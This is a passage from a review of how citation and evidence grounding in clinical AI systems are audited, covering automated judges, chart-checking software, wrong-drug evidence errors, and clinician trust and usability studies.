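*MedCite* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) measures citation quality in two ways. "Citation recall" is the share of statements fully supported by their citations taken together, and "citation precision" is the share of citations that support at least part of a statement. On BioASQ questions, GPT-4o had a recall of 53.9% when it cited sources while writing. The researchers then searched again for each finished statement and added the best matches, which raised recall to 84.9%. The wording of the answers stayed the same, so the whole gain came from better citations.

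Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller model, Llama 3 8B, with and without document retrieval before answering. With retrieval, the share of correct yes-or-no answers rose from 71.4% to 82.9%, but the share of statements with full support fell from 59.1% to 49.0%. Better support need not mean better answers because, as they explain, a citation can support a statement that does not help to answer the question.

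A very high rate can come from a lenient definition. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about six rare neuromuscular diseases and links claims to PubMed papers. The study reports 99% "claim-support agreement" for 200 pairs of claims and papers. GPT-4.1 compared each claim with the cited paper's abstract and judged that 53% of the claims followed directly from it, while 46% neither followed from it nor contradicted it. The 99% counts both groups, including seven pairs that cite papers a clinician had separately flagged as off-topic.

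The same researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to give PubMed identifiers for every claim, without any documents to work from. Of the 577 identifiers it produced, 94% belonged to real papers, but only 15.3% led to papers on neuromuscular disease. A clinician who checked only that the links worked would rarely notice a problem.

The table compares what each audit counted.

| Audit | Text used as evidence | What counts as success | Result |
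|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Short verbatim quotes | The quotes support every point of the claim | 13% to 78% of claims, depending on the model |
| SourceCheckup | Web sources | At least one source in the answer supports the statement | About 70% of statements, for GPT-4 with web search |
| Ma and colleagues | PubMed abstracts | One citation supports the sentence | 27% to 41% of citations |
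| Wang and colleagues | PubMed documents | All the citations together support the whole statement | 85% of statements, for GPT-4o with the added search |
| Ahmed and colleagues | PubMed abstracts | The abstract does not contradict the claim | 99% of pairs, of which 53% had direct support |

The length of the evidence also affects these rates. A detail missing from a one-line quote may well appear elsewhere in the abstract, so a model can score higher when the judge reads more text. Clinicians will see that support only if they read the longer text too.

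### Statements checked against a patient's chart

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) tested software that compares each statement about a patient with that patient's record. The researchers took the account of the hospital stay from the discharge summaries of 100 patients in a public database of intensive-care records. A language model wrote a second account of each stay from the clinical notes. The researchers divided both accounts into sentences and also into smaller claims, which gave 13,290 statements.

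Three clinicians labelled each statement as supported, not supported or not addressed by the notes. The majority decided the final label, and further physicians settled the 478 statements on which the three disagreed. "Not supported" covered both contradictions and partial support, so it is broader than Zhang and colleagues' label of the same name.

VeriFact breaks the patient's notes into short facts and retrieves those most relevant to the statement being checked, up to 50 in the tests. A language model then compares these facts with the statement, labels it and explains the label. In one example, according to an AI-written summary, doctors had put a patient on a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock, a dangerous reaction to infection. The notes showed that the tube was for a procedure, and VeriFact labelled the statement "not supported".

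For AI-written summaries, at its best settings, VeriFact matched the clinicians' final label for 92.7% of sentences and 88.8% of smaller claims. Two clinicians agreed with each other on 84.7% of the sentences and 88.5% of the smaller claims. Chung and colleagues conclude that the software probably does this task better than the average clinician.

That comparison favours the software, because a majority vote is a steadier standard than one colleague's opinion. If pairs of clinicians agree on 88.5% of claims, and every disagreement is two against one, then all three agree on about 83%. Each clinician would match the majority on about 94% of claims on average, compared with VeriFact's 88.8%. For sentences, the same calculation gives 92%, almost exactly VeriFact's result. The calculation somewhat overstates the clinicians' performance, since each one's vote helps to form the majority. Overall,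 the software seems to perform about as well as one clinician.

Clinicians agreed much less often on which statements lacked support. Among statements that at least one of the three had labelled "not supported", pairs of clinicians agreed only 31% to 34% of the time. A two-against-one split produces agreement in one pair out of three, so all three clinicians can rarely have agreed that a statement lacked support. Selecting statements this way favours disagreements, but the result still means that clinicians' judgments are a weak standard for the "not supported" label.

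VeriFact did worse on summaries that doctors had written, matching the clinicians on about 79% of statements even with the two negative labels merged. The original doctors had spoken to the patients and seen notes that were missing from the database, so the database did not contain much of what they wrote. Similarly, if a doctor edits an AI draft to add what a patient has just said, the new sentence could get a warning even if it is accurate.

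Dividing text into small claims can also create errors. One summary listed several tests, including a heart ultrasound, and then several conditions they had not found. The software turned this into a claim that the heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eyes, an area that a heart ultrasound cannot examine.

VeriFact assumes the record is correct and checks only what a summary contains, so it cannot catch errors in the record or omissions from the summary.

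### Who assigns the status

Most of these audits rely on an LLM judge, and a tool that labels claims for clinicians would probably need one too. Zhang and colleagues compared their judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, with two team members who had labeled 70 claims without seeing its verdicts. The judge agreed with one annotator at a kappa of 0.858 and the other at 0.810, about as closely as the annotators agreed with each other.

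The judge had labelled 30 of the claims "fully supported", and both annotators agreed with all 30. Of another 30 it had labelled "partially supported", one annotator thought four deserved full support and the other thought five did. The judge's errors were therefore mostly too strict, which fits its instructions to give less credit when in doubt. For a clinician, this judge's "fully supported" label would be a fairly dependable description of the quote, but roughly one in seven of its "partially supported" labels might be too strict.

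Thirty correct verdicts out of 30 are still compatible with an error rate of almost 10%. Contradictions were also too rare for the test to show how reliably the judge detects them.

The label a claim receives can depend on which model judges it. Zhang and colleagues repeated DeepSeek V4 Flash's verdicts with GPT-5 mini and Grok 4.3, which agreed with it at kappas of 0.788 and 0.647, respectively. Grok 4.3 was stricter, rating 53.6% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's quoted claims as fully supported, compared with 73.5% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. If a hospital changed the judge in its software, many labels could change even though the answers and evidence stayed the same.

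Some models used to judge citations agree poorly with doctors. Wang and colleagues tested eight models against medical doctors' verdicts on whether citations fully supported a statement. The two medical natural language inference (NLI) models, which are trained to decide whether one text follows from another, reached kappas of only 0.18 and 0.26. GPT-4o reached 0.41 and the best model, Mistral 7B, reached 0.62, while the doctors' agreement with each other was 0.83. Ma and colleagues also used an NLI model, though a different one, so some of the failures they report may be the model's errors.

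Adding examples to the prompt can change how many errors a language model finds when it checks facts. In *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, a language model compared facts with medical guidelines and marked each one true or false. Without examples, it caught 44% of the facts that experts considered false, and 95% of its "false" verdicts were right. With four examples, it caught 78%, but only 61% of its "false" verdicts were right. Even with four examples, it marked about half of the false facts in three other sets of questions as true.

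A judge also needs suitable evidence. Deka and Singh (2026), in *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, had language models label health claims as supported, contradicted or unaddressed. They scored the labels with macro-F1, which gives each of the three labels equal weight and has a maximum of 1. The average score was 0.65 with the reference evidence for each claim, 0.34 with abstracts that software had retrieved from PubMed, and 0.33 without any evidence. Part of the drop comes from the scoring. "Unaddressed" is a sensible label when the retrieved abstract is irrelevant, but it counts as an error if the reference evidence supports the claim.

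Ahmed and colleagues found that LLM judges rated fabricated citations as valid when they had no outside data to check them against. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by using ordinary software to confirm that each quote appears in the guideline before the LLM judge reads it.

### What an audit cannot show about readers

An audit checks every claim in its sample, but a clinician at work may check only one or two. The clinicians in Chung and colleagues' study spent 1,618 hours on their labels, or almost two and a half minutes per judgement. At that rate, checking an AI-written summary with 30 claims would take more than an hour. The agreement figures therefore come from careful readers with plenty of time and do not measure what a clinician would notice in a few seconds between patients.

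Clinicians also know things that a judge must ignore. A cardiologist who sees the statin claim may recognize the doses and need no further evidence, while a nurse in another specialty may need every number in the quote. The strict rate counts the missing doses as the same failure for both readers. It also counts a claim as fully supported even if the quote is so long or technical that few readers would finish it.

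Automated ratings can miss differences that clinicians see. Ahmed and colleagues asked three neurologists to rate answers from their system and from two versions without its citations. The neurologists rated the cited answers 0.67 to 1.65 points higher for ease of verification, but LLM judges' scores did not show this difference. The neurologists' ratings are opinions about the answers, and they do not show whether a doctor would open a citation, notice if it failed to support the claim, or change a prescription as a result.

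## Tests in which genuine evidence accompanies a wrong claim

In most of the shortfalls in Zhang and colleagues' audit, the claim contained a detail that the quote did not, so a reader could find the problem by comparing the two. That comparison does not reveal errors in which the quote is real and the claim matches its wording, but the passage is about a different drug or comes from a note that was itself mistaken. Researchers have studied these errors mainly through stress tests, which use conditions likely to make a model fail. Such tests help explain how an error arises and which models are prone to it, but they do not measure how often clinicians encounter it.

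### One drug's results under another drug's name

In *Deceptive Grounding*, Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (2026), of the medical AI company Lunit, studied answers that present clinical evidence about one drug as evidence about another. They call this form of wrong-entity evidence deceptive grounding. Every statement in such an answer comes from a real document, so checks for invented citations or for content that isn't in the sources don't detect the error.

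One test in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) uses the claim that pravastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug of the statin family, prevents coronary events such as heart attacks. The passages paired with the claim include one from 4S, a trial of a different statin, simvastatin. Suppose a doctor asks a RAG tool whether pravastatin prevents heart attacks. The search returns an extract from the 4S report because it shares most of the question's words. The extract compares "the treatment group" with the placebo group, and the name simvastatin appears only further up the page. Because the question was about pravastatin, the model writes, "In a large trial, pravastatin reduced heart attacks compared with placebo," and the tool attaches the extract as evidence.

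| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| The cited paper exists | Pass |
| The quote appears in the paper | Pass |
| The claim and the quote report the same effect | Pass |
| The quote is about the drug in the claim | Fail |

An LLM judge that receives only the claim and the extract has no reason to withhold full support. If the extract named simvastatin, the judge or a doctor might notice the mismatch.

Pravastatin's own trials have conflicting results. In Krishna and colleagues' test, the WOSCOPS trial supports the claim and the ALLHAT-LLT trial challenges it. The doctor in the example sees neither trial. If the question had been about a new drug with no such trials, the answer would have described a benefit that nobody had measured for that drug.

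### How often models make this error

Caruzzo and colleagues tested 13 models on a factorial benchmark, which systematically combines different conditions to separate the effect of each. Under the most adversarial conditions, the rate of deceptive grounding ranged from 8% to 87%, depending on the model. Among models with extra training on medical or biomedical text, the rate reached 86.7%, and the researchers conclude that this specialization makes the failure worse.

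They also measured a RAG system already in use, on 740 drug–disease pairs. Its rate was 7.8% overall and 13.6% for recently approved drugs. These figures are closer to practice than the benchmark's, but they still depend on which pairs the researchers chose. A clinic whose doctors ask mostly about long-established drugs might see a lower rate.

The search method may explain why new drugs fare worse. *Faithful by Design* (2026) describes a system for summarizing clinical trials that at first looked up drug names in an index of papers published up to December 2020. The system found no matching abstracts for pembrolizumab or bevacizumab, two widely used cancer drugs. The designers therefore had it search mainly by similarity of meaning and used name matches only to adjust the ranking. With such an index, a search for a drug approved in 2025 would have to rely on similarity alone, and the most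 similar papers may well be about an older drug of the same type.

Models can also confuse drugs when a bad search isn't the cause. In *What's in a Name?* (2026), researchers asked models about drugs that do not exist and examined 70 answers that treated them as real. In 55, at least some of the information belonged to a real drug, often because the model had mistaken the invented name for another name for that drug.

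To find the cause of deceptive grounding, Caruzzo and colleagues removed the entity-specific clinical evidence, such as results for a particular drug, from the retrieved documents. The error disappeared completely, but the models confabulated instead, making up evidence. A model pushed to provide evidence seems to use another drug's results if they are available and invent some if they are not. Invented evidence is easier to catch in a citation display, because the tool has no genuine passage to show beside it.

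### Checking what the evidence is about

Caruzzo and colleagues propose an entity check, which tests whether the cited evidence applies to the drug or disease in the question. Measured against human labels, 97.0% of the check's warnings were correct (precision), and it caught 98.7% of the answers with deceptive grounding (recall). If both rates held in the system the researchers studied, about 78 of every 1,000 answers would contain deceptive grounding. The check would catch 77 of them and raise two or three false alarms. False alarms would make up a larger share of the warnings in a system where deceptive grounding was rarer.

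The check requires identifying what the evidence is about. In the statin example, the extract does not name the drug, so the software would also need the paper's title or its description of the trial.

Matching the drug and disease may not be enough either. Krishna and colleagues pair a claim about olaparib, an ovarian cancer drug, with a trial that found a benefit from it. The claim concerns maintenance treatment after a patient's first chemotherapy, but the patients in the trial had cancer that had returned. A check that compared only the drug and the disease would pass this citation.

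In July 2026, Caruzzo and colleagues wrote that no existing evaluation framework checked entities. By November, the *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) listed criteria for judging how an answer uses evidence, including whether it accurately represents the evidence's subjects and conditions. The criteria also allow an answer to set aside a study because its population differs from the one in question.

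### Accurate facts in a misleading answer

An answer can also mislead even when every citation is about the right drug or disease. In *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators*, Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025) submitted 178 health queries to Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity, which both answer searches with cited summaries.

For queries with a doubtful premise, the researchers chose 13 diagnoses that the medical literature largely regards as controversial. Every answer from both services mentioned the dispute when they searched for the name alone, but only 56% of Google's answers and 69% of Perplexity's did so when they searched for the condition's symptoms, which presupposes that it exists. The other answers could list the symptoms accurately, with citations, and still lead the reader to believe that the disease is established.

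Other queries asked either why a procedure was safe or why it was dangerous, and the two versions led to largely different sources. On average, only about 16% of the pages Google cited for one or both versions appeared in both answers. For Perplexity, the figure was about 31%. Even when both answers used the same page, they used different parts of it, so a balanced article on double mastectomy could support both a reassuring answer and an alarming one.

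The services also left out information that readers need to interpret a fact. When asked about the complications of 28 procedures, Google gave complication rates for 4% of queries and Perplexity for 5%. According to one cited line, many patients choose a double mastectomy for personal reasons, including the wish to prevent the cancer's return. The source also states that the operation offers no preventive advantage over less invasive surgery, except for high-risk patients with certain genetic mutations. The line is accurate, but without that context it suggests a benefit most patients would not get.

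Wong and colleagues consider the objection that a tool should answer the question it receives, since users can open the sources and may already know the rest. A surgeon who asks for complications before a consent discussion probably wants only the list. The researchers reply that people tend to search for what they already believe, and that one-sided answers reinforce this. Their reply concerns the general public, and they note that separate tools exist for researchers and clinicians. The models they tested are also long out of date. Still, clinicians' questions contain assumptions too, and a doctor outside their specialty may not know that a diagnosis is disputed.

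One clinical trial often leads to several papers, and a tool can mislead readers by presenting them as separate support. Krishna and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a claim that the drug erenumab reduces migraines, along with a report of a trial called STRIVE. They then added either a later analysis of STRIVE or a report of an independent trial. When asked directly which paper was independent, the model answered correctly all ten times. But when asked to weigh the evidence for the claim, it counted the second STRIVE paper as independent confirmation in all five attempts. The same thing happened with the two other drug claims in the original test of this error.

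In two later tests, an instruction to group papers by trial reduced GPT-5.5's errors from four in five attempts to none, though results for other models were mixed. The whole study covers only 14 clinical topics, and repeated attempts on one topic can show that an error recurs consistently there but can't show that it is widespread.

### Errors with clean, conflicting and retrieved evidence

In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that the quality of the supplied evidence greatly affects how often models answer wrongly. They gave 34 models the same 200 multiple-choice radiology questions and varied the accompanying evidence. "Clean" evidence was a short explanation a clinician wrote to support the correct answer. "Conflicting" evidence was the same text with one distracting or partly conflicting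 sentence added. In two other conditions, software retrieved material from Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference, in a single step or through an "agentic" process with several rounds of searching and reasoning.

A radiologist marked which wrong options could lead to serious harm or mismanagement, and which contradicted the clean evidence. The researchers counted an error as dangerously overconfident if it was clinically risky and the model kept choosing nearly the same answer when asked repeatedly. The table gives the average across all models.

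| Evidence supplied | Correct | High-risk error | Contradicts the clean evidence | Dangerously overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 12.0% | 12.7% | 8.0% |
| Clean | 94.1% | 2.6% | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| Conflicting | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.6% | 2.3% |
| Retrieved in one step | 76.0% | 9.6% | 11.7% | 5.7% |
| Retrieved by the agentic process | 78.1% | 10.3% | 9.0% | 8.0% |

People who knew the answer wrote the clean evidence, so results with it are the best that could be hoped for. Even so, 2.3% of the model's answers contradicted the explanation it had just received. In those cases, a display could show a correct and relevant passage beside an answer that conflicts with it.

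Adding one sentence raised high-risk errors by about a third, although accuracy fell by only 1.6 percentage points. This was a mild test, because the rest of the text still supported the correct answer. A real disagreement, such as the one between the Task Force and the cardiologists over aspirin, might have a larger effect.

Results with retrieved evidence were much closer to those with no evidence than to those with clean evidence. The agentic process produced more correct answers than the single search, but also slightly more high-risk errors. About 47% of its wrong answers were high-risk, compared with 40% for the single search. A hospital that compared only their accuracy would miss this difference.

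A confidence score would not have helped readers much in spotting high-risk errors. With agentic retrieval, the models' average confidence, measured by how consistently they repeated an answer, was 96.8% for correct answers and 93.0% for high-risk errors.

The averages include some very small models, and many current systems would probably score better. Errors were also spread unevenly across questions, which the averages don't show. Without evidence, 53% to 97% of the models made a high-risk error on each of the 15 worst questions. Cross-checking with a second model would therefore help little on those questions, because it would often fail too.

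### When an AI-written note becomes the evidence

The error may already be in the patient's chart. Liu and colleagues, whose experiment with added diagnoses appeared earlier, give an example of how it could get there. A patient keeps asking about a cancer's return, and the doctor, who has no other reason to mention it, writes that it is "unlikely." An AI tool could take the remark to mean that the doctor is actively considering the diagnosis, and record it as a possibility. Liu and colleagues call such an entry a diagnostic overcall.

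In that experiment, at most 0.6% of summaries in any group stated the added diagnosis as confirmed. The prompt told the models to write only what the notes supported and to keep any expression of doubt, so a summary that repeated the note's "possible" followed the instructions. An LLM judge comparing that summary with the note would therefore rate it as fully supported, even though the only basis for the diagnosis was another model's error.

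Models included between 5.8% and 31.2% of the added diagnoses related to the patient's main illness in their summaries. The two models that scored highest for accuracy when summarizing the original records included the most added diagnoses, and the lowest-scoring model included the fewest. A model that reads the record more thoroughly may also be more likely to include a stray remark, so a better summarizer may not solve this problem.

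Longer insertions also reached the summary more often. Two models wrote the insertions. Those of one to six words from one model reached the summary in 6.6% of cases, compared with about 14% for those of seven to twelve words from either model. Liu and colleagues treat this result as suggestive because the groups were small.

They also tested AI-written notes with no planted error, adding summaries of earlier notes until these made up a quarter of the record. They compared the results with records padded with the same length of copied human text. With the AI-written summaries, the main model's account of the hospital stay contained about four more claims on average, and the share supported by the doctor's own account fell by 3.7 percentage points. The share that contradicted the doctor's account barely changed, so much of the extra material may have been true but not important enough for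 the doctor to include.

When a model only reworded the copied human notes, the results hardly changed, which suggests that the content of the AI summaries, not their style, caused the effect. The effect was modest, and the researchers did not simulate AI notes building up over several rounds.

### What a reader needs in order to notice the error

Some of these errors are visible in the excerpt, while others require the full source or evidence that the tool did not show.

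| Error | What the reader needs |
|---|---|
| The claim changes a number or softens an instruction | The excerpt |
| The evidence is about another drug or group of patients | The excerpt if it names them, otherwise the full paper |
| The claim drops a condition that appears elsewhere in the source | The full source |
| The answer counts two papers from one trial as separate evidence | The trial registration number in each paper |
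| The answer omits a dispute or an opposing study | Other sources, unless the cited source mentions it |
| A note contains an earlier AI error | The rest of the chart, the note's author or the patient |

The excerpt is most useful for catching small changes that an automated check has missed. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a blind expert review of 100 claims that software had accepted after checking them against European cardiology guidelines. Five were wrong, including two that gave the threshold for a type of fast heart rhythm as 175 beats a minute instead of 170. Another listed a Class IIa recommendation, which doctors should consider, as Class I, the strongest grade. After weighting the sample, the researchers estimated that 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong, with an uncertainty range of 0.7% to 6.7%.

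A reader who sees the guideline's exact line beside the claim could catch errors like these by comparing the numbers. A second LLM judge rejected three of the five and could not verify a fourth. But three of the five errors came from a group of 11 claims that the team included because the judges disagreed about them, so a second judge would probably catch a smaller share of errors in ordinary output.

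Readers can also see when an answer has softened its source's advice if the two are shown together. *Offline-First Quantized AI* (2026) describes an assistant for pregnant women that runs on a device without an internet connection. For itching at night, which can be a sign of a liver disorder that endangers the baby, the retrieved passage advised contacting a clinic promptly, but the answer suggested mentioning it at the next visit. In another case, the retrieved passage was only a heading, so nobody could tell what it had contributed to the answer.

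In *When Cases Get Rare* (2026), models received the case report that contained the answer and still made many mistakes. For several leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2, more than 40% of the errors came from doing a different task from the one in the question. A claim with this kind of error could match its excerpt perfectly, so the reader sometimes has to check the claim against the question as well.

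Readers who opened the full source would find the exception about double mastectomy and the name simvastatin, but a doctor who had seen only 4S would not learn about the ALLHAT-LLT trial, and a reader would not learn that a newer guideline had replaced the one cited. *MedRAGChecker* (2026) brings in some outside knowledge by comparing claims with a knowledge graph as well as the retrieved text. A knowledge graph is a database of known relationships, such as which drugs cause which side effects. The paper counts how often the comparison with the graph changes the verdict. Such a database could flag a drug claim that conflicts with established knowledge, but it has no record of whether a doctor ever suspected the diagnosis in a particular patient's chart.

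## What clinicians report in usability studies and trust trials

Clinicians can catch some of these errors by opening the evidence, but busy clinicians will open it only if doing so is quick and they see a reason to. In usability studies, clinicians try a display and rate it. Trust trials measure how far clinicians believe the output when evidence accompanies it. Both mostly record opinions, and a clinician can like a display but miss errors when using it, or trust advice that is wrong.

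### Opening the source with one click

Parambath and colleagues tested their chart summaries, which let the reader click any sentence to see its source, with 46 medical students, residents and senior physicians. In Zoom sessions of about 30 minutes, held between November 2023 and January 2024, participants thought aloud while they read summaries of two invented charts. One chart described an emergency visit for an ankle injury, and the other covered several years of appointments with different specialists.

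The participants gave the interface an average of 86.25 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard ten-item questionnaire. They also rated how likely they were to recommend it, from 0 to 10. Twenty-two people answered 9 or 10, and six answered 6 or less. The net promoter score, which is the percentage in the first group minus the percentage in the second, was 35 on a scale from −100 to 100.

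Participants said they normally have to scroll through a whole note to find where a statement came from. They liked having no citation markers or confidence scores in the text, because these would have interrupted their reading. They didn't want to check every statement, and clicked on those that were clinically important, unexpected or likely to affect a decision.

Checking selectively saves time, but it works best on errors that look odd. The tentative diagnoses that Liu and colleagues planted in hospital notes were often plausible alongside the patient's main illness, so a reader might see no reason to click on one. Parambath and colleagues did not measure whether participants noticed unsupported statements, or how quickly and accurately they checked the statements they chose. The team had also refined the summaries using clinicians' feedback beforehand, so there may have been few errors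 to find.

The study tested only one interface, so participants compared it with their memories of other systems. Two of the three authors work for the vendor, Abstractive Health, and the participants were volunteers who each received a $25 gift card. The scores are reasonable evidence that clinicians find the click easy and pleasant to use, but not that it makes anyone safer or faster.

### Whether summaries and drafts save time

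Verma and colleagues measured speed and accuracy directly in their pilot study of heart failure summaries. Eight physicians answered 19 questions about each of eight real patients, such as whether the patient had had a heart ultrasound in the past six months. They alternated between using the record alone and using it with an AI summary that listed its sources.

Physicians took an average of 9.45 minutes per case with the summary and 10.30 minutes without it. Their accuracy was 86.7% with the summary and 88.1% without it. Both differences could be due to chance, although a study with eight physicians could easily miss a real saving of a minute. Practice made a larger difference than the summary, since physicians averaged 12.50 minutes on their first case and 8.57 on their last.

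Yet seven of the eight physicians said the summaries would save them time, and all eight said they were likely or very likely to use them. Verma and colleagues suggest that the test underestimated the benefit because it gave the physicians the questions, whereas doctors in a hospital return to a chart several times, with interruptions, and have to remember what to look for. That may be true, but it is still a prediction. For now, the gap between the physicians' expectations and the measured times is a reason for caution about time savings that clinicians only report.

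Physicians who answered more of the questions from the summary alone finished faster. The summary may have sped them up, or they may have relied on it most for patients with simple histories. Relying on it did not seem to reduce accuracy. Physicians were right 88.0% of the time when they used the summary and 86.4% when they used the record.

Clinicians used the summary without opening the record for 82.7% of questions about past heart procedures, but for only 27.6% of questions about reasons not to prescribe ACE inhibitors, a common group of heart drugs. Verma and colleagues think it is easier to confirm that a summary mentions something than to trust that anything it leaves out is also missing from the record. Evidence excerpts have the same limitation, because no single passage can show that hundreds of notes never mention a reason not to prescribe a drug.

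The physicians valued the references for checking the summaries, particularly when notes disagreed. But some disregarded an entire summary after noticing what seemed to be a minor inaccuracy. The references could have helped these physicians separate the error from the accurate statements around it, but didn't.

Even a good draft may save no time if a doctor has to check all of it. *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026; not the Zhang team that audited guideline quotes) describes a tool that drafts reports for patients with long-term illnesses. The reports cover topics such as whether patients are taking their medication and measuring their blood pressure. Graphs of the patient's data appear beside the relevant sentences, so the physician can check the text without leaving the page.

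Three physicians reviewed 24 of these drafts. They changed an estimated 8.3% of the content and found one minor safety concern, which they corrected. They also rated each draft from 1 to 10 on twelve qualities, where 5 meant equal to the reports they write by hand, which usually take them at least 15 minutes. The average rating was 4.86, about as good as their own work. The rating for time saved was 4.79, not significantly different from no saving.

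Zhang, Yu and colleagues describe an accountability paradox in which physicians remain responsible for every sentence in the report and so have to check each one, however accurate the model is. They add that malpractice insurance often covers human error but excludes incidents involving AI, which gives physicians another reason to check everything.

The explanation is plausible, but the study supports it only weakly. Nobody timed the reviews, so the result rests on three people's impressions. Their average ratings for time saved were 4.00, 5.00 and 5.38, and the lowest came from a physician who generally gave lower marks. More than half the cases were also urgent, and a full check makes most sense for those.

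The task may explain why these physicians checked everything while Parambath and colleagues' participants checked selectively. Someone reading a summary to get to know a patient can check only what matters, but someone approving a report that a patient will receive is responsible for all of it. If so, a quick link to the evidence saves the most time when clinicians are getting to know a patient, but more errors will also go unchecked in that situation.

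In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) observed 12 clinicians working through complex case descriptions with AI tools. When free to use a chatbot as they liked, the clinicians tended to scan its output for one detail that confirmed what they were thinking and then move on. They engaged more deeply when the researchers had them first write a note to a specialist and use it as the prompt. The study compared ways of interacting with AI rather than ways of showing evidence, but it suggests that clinicians looking for confirmation may accept a citation marker without reading the excerpt.

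### Lower trust without more editing

In the PaperTrail experiment described earlier, lower trust did not lead to more editing. The 26 participants were scientists and engineers at NASA. Martin-Boyle and colleagues gave them AI-written drafts of about 300 words on four papers about Mars exploration and suggested that they spend 20 minutes improving each draft. A chatbot answered questions about the papers.

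In the comparison interface, clicking a highlighted sentence in the chatbot's answer already showed the source's exact words. PaperTrail added claim-by-claim matching, with red cards for relevant claims the answer had left out.

| Measure | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model, from 1 to 7 | 4.22 | 3.68 | Yes |
| Usability of the interface | 5.05 | 4.48 | Yes |
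| Confidence in the edited text, from 1 to 7 | 4.27 | 4.05 | No |
| Similarity of the edited text to the AI draft, from 0 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.75 | No |

The last row is the researchers' measure of reliance. They counted the words a participant added, deleted or replaced, ignoring very common words, divided the count by the length of the longer text, and subtracted the result from 1. A score of 0.75 means that about a quarter of the words changed. The measure treats all these words alike, so correcting one wrong number hardly changes the score, even though that might be the most valuable edit. Participants may have made better edits with PaperTrail, but this measure would not have shown it.

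More than half of the participants mentioned time pressure, and the system took about 90 seconds to answer a new question. One participant wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". The researchers excluded 12 other people who had completed the study, including some who had rushed through without using the interface and some who were put off by the slow responses, so the results describe the more engaged participants.

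With ordinary citations, people who trusted the model more changed less of its text (a correlation of 0.57, where 1 would be a perfect match), but with PaperTrail the correlation was only 0.06. Trust ratings can therefore predict behaviour fairly well with one display and hardly at all with another, which matters for any trial that measures only trust.

### Trust in cancer treatment advice

In a much larger trial, published in May 2026, dividing advice into claims had the opposite effect and increased trust. Adams, Marx and colleagues randomized 356 clinicians, who gave 7,476 trust ratings to AI recommendations for treating cancer. Atomic fact-checking, which splits a recommendation into small claims and links each one to the guideline behind it, raised the share of clinicians expressing trust from 26.9% to 66.5%.

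The standardized effect (Cohen's d) was 0.94, so the average ratings differed by almost one standard deviation. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating given with fact-checking would be higher than one given without it about three times out of four. More traditional ways of making AI advice transparent also raised trust, but their effects were only 0.25 to 0.50.

This is good evidence that clinicians find claims with guideline links more convincing than conventional explanations. It does not show whether they were right to be convinced, because the two percentages do not separate trust in sound recommendations from trust in unsound ones. A rise from 26.9% to 66.5% would be welcome if the recommendations were sound but alarming if they were not.

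The percentages also do not separate the effect of the guideline links from the effect of any verdict shown with them. Six of the trial's eleven authors had worked on *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, whose software labelled facts true or false and missed some of the false ones. If a display showed clinicians such verdicts, a false claim that the software had missed would be labelled "true", and clinicians might trust it more as a result. If it showed only the claims and guideline passages, clinicians would have to compare them themselves.

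Several differences could explain why trust rose here and fell with PaperTrail. Martin-Boyle and colleagues compared PaperTrail with an interface that already showed source passages, while Adams and colleagues measured the rise from a less transparent baseline. PaperTrail also drew attention to what an answer lacked, and its users had a low opinion of the text, which one compared to the work of "an eighth grader". Trust should rise when a display finds backing for most claims and fall when it exposes gaps. Both groups may therefore have responded sensibly, and we can't tell which display is better from the direction of the change.

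### Comparisons in which the answers differed too

*Enhancing clinicians’ trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (Carl, Hetz and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT with UroBot, the team's own urology chatbot, which gives references in the text and previews of the source passages. Thirty urologists assessed both tools' responses to ten urological cancer cases.

| Share of responses | UroBot | ChatGPT |
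|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | 73% | 50% |
| Adequate source attribution | 74% | 30% |
| Verifiable sources | 84% | 35% |

The urologists also preferred UroBot when asked which tool they trusted. Twenty-eight percent of ChatGPT's citations were outdated or led to nonexistent sources, and 83% did not name a specific section. UroBot's citations gave the guideline's subsection and page.

The trial cannot show how much of the added trust came from the references. *Application of Large Language Models in Chronic Disease Care*, a systematic review, lists UroBot as GPT-4o combined with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), so the model had guideline text to work from. Its recommendations were better, which alone would justify more trust even if every reference were hidden. To isolate the effect of showing references, researchers would have to present the same answers with and without them.

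The urologists rated correctness, and the previews may have influenced their ratings. A guideline passage beside the answer can help a doctor recognize a correct recommendation, but it can also make a doubtful one look sound.

The percentages also illustrate the difference between support and correctness. If they count the same responses, at least 11% of UroBot's responses had verifiable sources but no correct recommendation (84% minus 73%), and at least 15% of ChatGPT's had a correct recommendation but no verifiable sources. Ten cases are too few for precise estimates, but both combinations evidently occur when specialists judge answers to realistic questions.

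*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to holding the model constant. The study used 315 cases, drawn largely from medical examinations and textbooks, and had OpenAI's o3 answer each one twice. The first time, o3 could search the literature, analyse images and use clinical calculators, and the physicians could see these steps. The second time, it had no tools. An older model, GPT-4o, gave a third answer without any visible reasoning.

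Three physicians compared the results without knowing which model produced them. They found the reasoning with tools more trustworthy in 84.1% of cases. They also ranked the three final answers by how willing they would be to adopt them. o3 with tools came first in 48.9% of cases, o3 without tools in 32.1%, and GPT-4o in 19.0%.

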